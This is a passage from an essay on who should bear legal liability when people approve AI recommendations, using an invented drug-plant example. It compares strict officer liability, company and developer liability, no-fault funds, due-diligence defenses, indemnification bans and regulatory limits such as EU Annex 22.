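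| Tracy Lawrence | Notary | Whether to notarize | Willful false notarization | Charges dismissed |
| Lorraine Brown | President of DocX | The whole signing system | Intent to defraud | Parent company paid $35 million |
| Jo Hamilton | Subpostmaster | Her own branch, but not Horizon | Dishonesty | No charges by the end of 2025 |

None of these people faced a strict liability charge, although critics often use cases like theirs to argue against strict liability. A fault requirement protected Forkner but not Hamilton. Such a requirement can work against junior people, because the fault of the person nearest the accident is usually the easiest to prove. Video showed where Vasquez was looking, but not what her managers were thinking when they removed the second driver.

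### What mock jurors do with the machine's share

Jurors may want to blame an AI system, but it cannot be a defendant. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) tested who gets that blame. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each two of four invented civil cases. In one case an AI system deleted a company's data, and in another an editor gave an author's manuscript to an AI system that later leaked it.

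Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both cases, 69 (36%) had given the AI some fault in at least one. The AI received a share of the fault in 97 of the 389 usable verdicts. In 71 of those 97 (73%), the company did not take over all of the AI's share. Some of it went to the user but not the victim in 31 verdicts, to the victim but not the user in 23, and to both in 17.

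The 73% figure probably overstates the shift. A juror might first assign 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the juror then removes the AI and keeps the other shares in proportion, they become about 12%, 47% and 41%. The user's share rises by six points even though the juror has not changed their mind about anyone. Another participant who gave the same first answer ended with 25%, 30% and 45%, so the company's share fell both in absolute terms and relative to the others.

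By this stricter test, blame shifted from the company to the victim or the user in 26 of 95 verdicts (27%). The user took a larger relative share in 16 of them, or about 4% of all usable verdicts in the study. The stricter test is better unless one already believes a company should answer for everything its AI does. Nguyen and colleagues discuss that view but don't commit to it.

Some of the shifts may also be ordinary inconsistency, because no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI included both times. The users in these cases had chosen to use the AI, whereas an approver reviews its output because an employer requires it.

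In a final stage, the researchers taught participants how the percentages of fault they assigned would affect compensation. Some learned rules under which a small change in fault could decide whether the victim was paid in full. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed the relevant threshold, and participants who explained such a change cited the facts of the case, not the money.

Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier research with mixed results. One experiment found that when a human driver and an automated one both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less. Another found that people blamed automated drivers more. A study found that real jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. None of these findings suggests that juries would routinely blame an approver to protect a company, but some jurors might.

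### Choosing who signs

A company chooses who signs its documents, though not whom prosecutors charge. Suppose the director of the invented drug plant, worried about being prosecuted, moves the release signature from the quality manager to a new, low-paid "release coordinator" who sees only the software's recommendation. If the law punished whoever signed, this change would protect the director without making patients any safer.

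The best reply to the fear that strict liability would fall on junior staff is that *Park* bases liability on authority, not on who signed. A coordinator with no authority to hold a batch would therefore have a good defense, but the director could still be liable.

The director could respond by giving the coordinator authority only on paper. Her job description might say that she can hold any batch and order any test, while her schedule allows ten minutes per batch and her budget allows no tests. DocX did something similar when it named Linda Green as a bank vice president in its documents. To detect this, a court would need to know how often the coordinator had held a batch, whether anyone overruled her, and who refused to pay for tests. The company keeps those records, and the subpostmasters' experience shows that getting them can take a long time.

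Dividing the work could also hide the problem. If five coordinators each approve 50 of the plant's 250 batches without checking, the plant still has about a 92% chance of shipping at least one bad batch in a year, but each coordinator has only about a 40% chance of approving one. None is likely to build up a record of repeated failures like the one that hurt John Park at trial. Only someone who compared all five records would notice the pattern, and the director could choose not to compare them.

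A test of real authority also does little to protect people whose authority is narrow. Vasquez could brake, and the quality manager can hold a batch. A rule like *Park* would let prosecutors also charge the people who set the driver's or manager's working conditions, but prosecutors could still choose to charge only the driver or the manager.

The test also does not cover false certificates. Suppose the coordinator has ten minutes to review a batch record that takes an hour to read, but must sign the company's statement that she has reviewed all of it. She cannot sign truthfully, much as Cigna's doctors could not have reviewed every claim they denied. She would be making a false statement each time, whatever her authority. Prosecutors could hold the people who wrote the certificate and set the pace liable only by proving that they knew it was false or encouraged her to sign it anyway.

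Many defendants plead guilty and so never argue to a jury that they lacked authority. Of the 308 people convicted in Garrett's study, 266 (86%) pleaded guilty, as did Vasquez, Lawrence and Hamilton. A junior approver who cannot afford a long trial may do the same, even with a strong powerlessness defense. The test would therefore protect such people mainly if prosecutors had to apply it before bringing charges, by finding out who chose the system, who set the workload and who could have paid for better checks.

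## What could be used instead of strict officer liability?

An obvious alternative to punishing individuals is to hold the company liable for bad batches. At the hypothetical drug plant, the company chose the software, set the quality manager's workload and decided how much to spend on testing. It also holds most of the records that would show what went wrong.

### Making the company pay

American law already largely provides an alternative for injured patients, who can sue the maker of a contaminated drug. In most states, the maker is liable even if it took all possible care. The patient does not have to find out who approved the batch or why the software recommended it. Strict officer liability adds little for that patient, because a fine on the quality manager goes to the government.

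But most AI recommendations do not concern defective products. Someone whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a scan usually has to show that somebody broke a duty or a contract. Petrin argues in the 2026 paper that this will get harder as AI does more of the work, because most claims against companies depend on attributing a person's wrongdoing to the company.

Petrin would judge the company as a whole. Suppose the plant's purchasing staff knew the vendor had tested the software on only 20 batches, but assumed the laboratory would catch the software's mistakes. The laboratory had stopped testing most batches, assuming the quality manager was reviewing them, and the operations staff had cut her reviews to ten minutes because they thought the software was reliable. It might be hard to prove that any one of these people was careless, but together they left patients with almost no protection.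 A court following Petrin would ask only whether the company had met an objective standard of care. Some American courts already combine the acts or knowledge of several employees in this way.

Petrin thinks this would leave few gaps, since harm from AI usually stems from a failure in how a company designed, tested, chose or supervised the system. Courts have also been unwilling to let companies disown their software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its website chatbot gave a customer. Petrin therefore sees no need for strict liability for all AI harm, because the risks vary so much between uses, but accepts that it may suit particular uses. Releasing injectable drugs seems to be one such use.

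Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, would begin with strict liability for companies. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), he argues that a company's ignorance of how its AI works should be "the exact opposite of a defense", and that nobody can expect victims to prove that a machine acted unreasonably. Under his proposal, companies might eventually earn a defense by showing, with reliable evidence, that their system is safer than human decision-making alone. The drug company would then have a reason to measure how much contamination the software and the manager each miss.

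Under either approach, the quality manager pays nothing if a bad batch ships, so the company has to give her a reason to check. It is well placed to do so because it sets her hours, targets and pay. Petrin expects the personal fault of managers to matter much less in the long run. Managers would mainly have to keep good systems and controls in place, and if courts still judged them personally, it would be on that work. But an executive who cuts the testing budget may collect a bonus and leave before a court makes the shareholders pay.

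### Are penalties just a cost of business?

Justice Frankfurter worried in 1943 that companies would treat fines as a "license fee". Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that scholars still disagree about whether fines can deter an organization that nobody can imprison. Strine adds that shareholders often recover their whole investment from companies that never pay for the damage they do.

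It is fine for a company to treat a penalty as a cost if the penalty is high enough. Suppose a contaminated batch does $1 million of harm, and a thorough laboratory test costs $5,000 and catches nine out of ten contaminated batches. If 1% of batches are contaminated, each test prevents an average of $9,000 of harm, so a company that has to pay for all the harm will buy the test. But many patients never learn that a drug made them ill. If the company ends up paying for only a tenth of the harm, the test saves it an average of only $900, so it will ship the batch untested. Courts would have to multiply the damages by about six to change that.

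The company can also run the plant through a subsidiary to limit how much it can lose. Testing all 250 batches would cost $1.25 million a year. A subsidiary with assets of $500,000 cannot lose that much, so it has no financial reason to buy the tests. Strine would let liability pass up the chain of ownership until it reaches a company that can pay in full. If even the company at the top cannot, its investors would have to pay.

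A no-fault fund would avoid the problem of a subsidiary with no money to pay claims. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes strict or no-fault schemes for particular sectors, because it is often impossible to separate what the person contributed from what the AI did. The United States has had such a fund for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax on each dose. A similar levy on drug batches would fund quick payments to patients, but it would do little to encourage checking unless plants with worse records paid more.

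### Treating the software as an employee

*Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) proposes extending employers' liability for their employees to any algorithm that a company substantially controls and substantially benefits from. Without a rule like this, a company can reduce its liability by replacing people with software.

The proposal matters less where a person approves the output, since the company is already liable for that person's carelessness. At the drug plant, it would matter if the quality manager did everything right but the software made a mistake. A court could presumably ask whether a human inspector who misread the production data in the same way would have been negligent. If so, the company would be liable for the software's mistake as it would be for the inspector's.

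The plant benefits from the software, but whether it controls the software is open to dispute. The plant decides when to use the software, while the vendor may decide how the software works and when to update it. A company that wanted to avoid liability could leave as many settings as possible to the vendor and argue that the vendor was the software's real employer. In *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023), Diamantis sets out criteria for any rule that makes companies liable for algorithms, and concludes that most of the available liability models fail them.

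### Making the developer pay

New European Union product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product. They apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. A person who suffers injury, or damage to personal property or data, can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

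Two provisions help people harmed by opaque software. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, if technical complexity would make it excessively difficult to prove. A vendor therefore gains less by saying nobody can explain its system.

A European patient harmed by a contaminated drug would most naturally sue the drug company. The patient might also sue the software vendor, but the vendor could dispute that its software was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. It could say that it had disclosed the 1% error rate and told customers to have a person check every recommendation. A court might answer that the vendor should have foreseen that people would trust the software and stop checking. The rules cover manufacturers, importers and certain other businesses, so the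 quality manager herself would not be liable under them.

The United States has no federal equivalent, but the proposed AI LEAD Act comes closest. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, it would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private parties, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers. It is less generous to victims than the European rules because, according to the bill's text as reproduced by congress.wiki, claimants would have to prove that the developer failed to design the system with reasonable care. For opaque software, that could require expensive experts and access to the developer's records.

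Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that under the bill, if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the company using the system may be liable in its place. That company could then try to recover the developer's share. The drug company would therefore have a reason to check that its vendor has money or insurance. The bill would also stop developers from using contracts to limit their liability unreasonably.

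Other proposals divide responsibility differently:

- **The SAFE AI Act.** This bipartisan House proposal concerns the most advanced models. Its sponsors want civil penalties, emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months.
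- **The Trump America AI Act.** This Senate discussion draft would place a duty to prevent foreseeable harm on companies that use AI as well as on developers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). It would therefore cover the drug company directly. Another Senate draft, described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), combines a duty of care for AI firms with an override of state AI laws.
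- **A model state bill.** The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Businesses that deploy the models and people who use them would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to make them cover its losses. The Future of Life Institute's full text also rules out the defense that the AI acted autonomously or unexpectedly. A few contaminated batches would probably not count as a catastrophe.
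- **The RISE Act.** This 2025 Senate bill goes the other way. It offers developers a conditional shield from liability if they publish information about their models, as VentureBeat (2025) reported. The shield concerns AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use in their work, and those professionals would remain responsible for their advice.

The RISE Act would put more pressure on approvers, who are often professionals. Some of the stricter bills might do the same by accident. The SAFE AI Act's liability for unintended actions easily covers a model that breaks into a company's computers on its own. It is much less clear that software took an action against a patient when it recommended a batch and the quality manager released it. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which Wu describes as dealing with harm caused by developers' AI agents, raises the same difficulty. Developers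 could exploit this uncertainty by requiring customers to have a person approve every output, then blaming that person. A bill could prevent this by stating that human approval does not, by itself, break the link between the developer and the harm.

### Prosecuting the company

Suing a company may compensate its victims without declaring that it did anything wrong. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, argues that only a conviction publicly condemns the conduct. A criminal court can also order a company to withdraw a system, or put the company on probation and make it build a compliance program under supervision. If the objection is that companies treat fines as a cost of business, these orders answer it better than a larger fine, because a company cannot simply pay and carry on.

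Slabe models the proposal on Britain's offense of failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that a company had developed and deployed an AI system that caused serious enough harm. The company would then be guilty unless it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe places this burden on the company because it holds the evidence.

Slabe considered and rejected two alternatives. Strict criminal liability would convict a company even if it could prove it had done everything right, which would weaken the condemnation a conviction carries and might deter useful work. Treating the AI as an employee, as Diamantis suggests, has the same drawback in American criminal law, where a company is liable for an employee's crime no matter how good its safeguards were. It would also require a court to infer a guilty state of mind from patterns in the AI's behavior, and investigating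 those patterns could be slow and expensive.

As worded, Slabe's offense might cover the software vendor but not the drug company, which deployed the system without developing it. A legislature could easily fix this by writing "developed or deployed". The company would then have to defend its testing, staffing and choice of vendor in court, and the quality manager would probably be a witness instead of a defendant.

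However, the defense gives the company a reason to produce a procedure that told the manager to read every page of the software's analysis, and then blame her for not following it. A court should reject that argument if nobody could have followed the procedure in ten minutes.

Companies can also arrange for the part of the business that a conviction would harm least to be the one convicted. In 2009 the drug company Pfizer agreed to a $2.3 billion settlement over the marketing of several drugs, including the painkiller Bextra. A subsidiary pleaded guilty to a felony, and Pfizer itself remained in the federal health programs. Slabe expects few convictions in any case and thinks the offense would work mainly by changing how companies behave.

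### A defense for people who took care

Canada has allowed a similar defense for regulatory offenses since 1978, when its Supreme Court decided *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie*. The city of Sault Ste. Marie had hired a company to dispose of its garbage, and the company dumped it beside a creek. Prosecutors charged both with polluting the water.

Justice Brian Dickson thought it would often be too hard to prove what a polluter knew, but unfair to convict one who had taken proper care. He settled on a compromise. The prosecution must prove that the pollution happened, and the accused can then escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable care. An employer has to show that it set up a proper system to prevent the offense and took reasonable steps to make the system work. (Canadian courts call this "strict liability" and use "absolute liability" for offenses with no such defense.)

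Dickson also doubted that absolute liability made people more careful, since taking care is no defence. In 1985 the Canadian Supreme Court went further, ruling that a law may not combine absolute liability with the possibility of prison.

In the earlier example of 100 drug plants, about 29 managers shipped at least one bad batch in a year, and about 20 of them had been careful. Under the Canadian rule, those 20 would have a defense, and the nine careless managers probably would not. Prosecutors would not need to prove what anyone was thinking. Each manager would have good reason to do a real check and record it, though some would be tempted to write the record without doing the check.

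A manager who took care still has to prove it. If the evidence is evenly balanced, she loses, whereas she would win if prosecutors had to prove negligence. It is fair to place this burden on the company, because the company keeps the logs, the test results and the emails about the budget. The manager may lose access to all of them on the day she is suspended. I think a legislature should therefore require companies to prove that they took care, but require prosecutors to prove that a junior approver was negligent.

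The law could also limit personal liability to senior people and require them to take reasonable steps, as Britain does in finance, although there is too little evidence from there to show how well this works. The plant director would have to make sure that someone had tested the software and that the quality manager had time to review its recommendations. If the director failed to do this, the director would be penalized instead of the quality manager. To stop companies from avoiding the rule with modest job titles, "senior" should mean having authority over the budget, the staffing or the choice of system. A company might still spread those decisions across committees so that nobody clearly made them, but British banks have to name one person for each area in advance, which makes that harder.

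### What should an approver have before the law blames her?

A legislature that wants approvers to remain liable could first require proof that they had a fair chance to do the job. Four conditions seem essential:

1. The approver could refuse, and her refusal would have stopped the decision.
2. She had enough time to make a proper check.
3. She could see the test results, records and system logs that the check required.
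4. The law protected her from punishment at work for refusing.

Laws on self-driving cars already try to match liability to control. Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, compare models from Singapore, France and Britain, and find that all three draw clear lines between liability and immunity. Britain's version, which became law in 2024, protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but requires them to take over when the car issues a proper request. Giannini and Kwik warn that such a request is fair only if tests have shown that people can respond to it. They also recommend training and licensing users.

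The drug plant could test its approvals in a similar way. It could slip the records of known bad batches into the queue and count how many a trained manager catches in ten minutes. If most managers miss nearly all of them, ten minutes is not enough, even if the company claims otherwise in its procedures.

The condition about logs may be the hardest to meet, because the logs may not exist. Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version or settings that shaped a particular result. If the software began to miss contamination after an update, the manager might be unable to prove it. Courts should hold missing records against the company that failed to keep them, not against her.

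Protection from retaliation is also incomplete. Since 2011, federal law has barred food companies from firing workers who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe violates the food and drug act. The provision does not cover drug makers. Even a good law of this kind cannot fully protect a manager who holds a batch because she is unsure, since she may have no violation to cite. Letting her send a doubtful batch for testing without justifying the delay would help.

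The conditions could backfire if they only protected the approver. A company could give her too little time, and then nobody would ever be liable. Whenever a condition is not met, liability should pass to the company and to any senior person who chose to withhold what she needed. That would give the company a reason to provide real authority and time, which it might otherwise provide only on paper.

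### Should employers and insurers be allowed to pay?

Personal liability has little effect if someone else pays. American law sometimes forbids companies from paying for their staff. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which punishes the bribery of foreign officials, a company may not pay a fine that a court imposes on its officer or employee. The 2022 SEC rule on recovering executives' pay also bars companies from reimbursing executives for the pay they lose. British financial firms may not pay a regulator's fine for an employee or buy insurance against one.

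A ban on employers paying these fines makes sense for a plant director, who can afford a fine and could have prevented the problem by spending more on tests. The employer might still make up the loss with a larger bonus the next year, so regulators would need to look at pay as well. A fine that the employer is not allowed to pay may ruin a junior approver, which is another reason to fine only senior people.

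Any ban should exempt the cost of a legal defense, so that a quality manager does not plead guilty because she cannot afford a lawyer.

Insurance for victims is different because it makes sure they get paid. The company's insurer also has a reason to look at how the plant uses its software. It might charge more if nobody tests the batches, or refuse to cover the plant, which would put some pressure on the company before any patient was harmed. An insurer that charged every plant the same price would reduce that pressure, since a careless plant would pay no more than a careful one.

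### Limiting where opaque software may be used

All of these rules apply after something has gone wrong. A regulator could instead decide in advance which recommendations a company may rely on. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, which would add rules on AI to its guide to good drug manufacturing, and consulted on it until October.

For uses that directly affect patient safety or product quality, the draft allows only models that no longer learn and always give the same output for the same data. It excludes generative AI and large language models from those uses. A model would have to perform at least as well as the process it replaced. During testing, the company would have to record which features of the data led to a decision, so that staff could check whether those features made sense. The draft also recommends recording a confidence score for each result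 and marking doubtful cases as undecided.

The batch software would not qualify if it kept learning or if it were a chatbot that could answer differently each time. But a frozen neural network could qualify even if nobody could fully explain it. The draft does more to keep a system's test record valid than to make the system easy to understand.

If the plant broke such a rule, an inspector could act without waiting for a contaminated batch or proving what anyone knew. The company would bear most of the burden, since it would have to do more testing or give up some useful software. It might try to avoid the rule by describing the release recommendation as a minor aid to the manager's own decision. An inspector could test that claim by checking how often the manager disagrees with the recommendation.

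Utah's acne-prescribing pilot limits what the AI may prescribe and reduces physician review in stages. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review prescriptions after they are issued, and after that they check a weekly sample.

A review of the first 100 approvals could easily miss a problem. If 1% of prescriptions were harmful, physicians who caught every mistake would still have a 37% chance of finding none in the first 100. After 500 prescriptions, that chance would fall below 1%, but it would be about 8% if they caught only half of the mistakes. Checking afterwards is reasonable for an acne cream because most harm would be mild and reversible. It would be much riskier for an injected drug because the batch could reach hundreds of patients before anyone checked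 the prescriptions.

At 250 batches a year, the drug plant would need two years to reach 500. The vendor might update the software several times before then, and each important update should restart the count. Weekly samples are also slow to reveal a change. Suppose the share of bad batches rose from 1% to 5%, and the plant thoroughly tested one random batch a week. It would take an average of 20 weeks to find a bad one, and the plant would have made about 100 batches by then.

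One clear advantage of staged review over permanent approval is that a company can afford to pay properly for the most intensive checking, because people know it will end. But the company also has a reason to cheat, because finding fewer errors lets it reduce the checks sooner. The pay of the physicians or laboratory staff who look for errors should therefore not depend on the company's sales targets, and the regulator should see their results.

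### Comparing the rules

The table assumes that each rule applies alone, although a legislature could combine several. "Junior staff" includes approvers such as the claims reviewer, who have little say over the system or their workload.

| Rule | Deterrence | Fairness to junior staff | Compensation for victims | Ease of proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict officer liability | Uncertain, because prosecutions are rare | Poor, unless courts look closely at real authority | None from a fine | Easy: a violation and the power to prevent it |
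| Strict civil liability for the company | Strong if victims come forward and the company has assets | Good, though the company may still discipline them | Good if the company can pay | Fairly easy: the harm and its link to the company |
| No-fault fund | Weak, unless careless companies pay more | Good | Quick and reliable | Very easy |
| Company liable for software as for an employee | Fairly strong, but companies may give up control to vendors | Good | Good if the company can pay | Harder: control, benefit and the software's mistake |
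| Developer liable for defective software | Strong for developers, weaker for the companies that use it | Good, unless human approval shields the developer | Good if the developer can pay | Moderate in the EU, harder under the AI LEAD Act |
| Company offense with a due diligence defense | Potentially strong, but convictions would be few | Mixed, because the company may blame the approver | Little, unless the court orders it | Fairly easy, because the company must prove its care |
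| Reasonable-steps duty for senior people | Aimed at those who control budgets, with little evidence so far | Good | None from a fine | Moderate: someone must reconstruct what the manager did |
| Approver liable only if the four conditions hold | Moderate, if liability otherwise passes to the company | Good if courts look beyond the job description | Little from the approver | Hard: the four conditions as well as carelessness |
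| Limits on use and staged review | Can prevent harm, but depends on inspections | Good | None | Easy: whether the company followed the rule |
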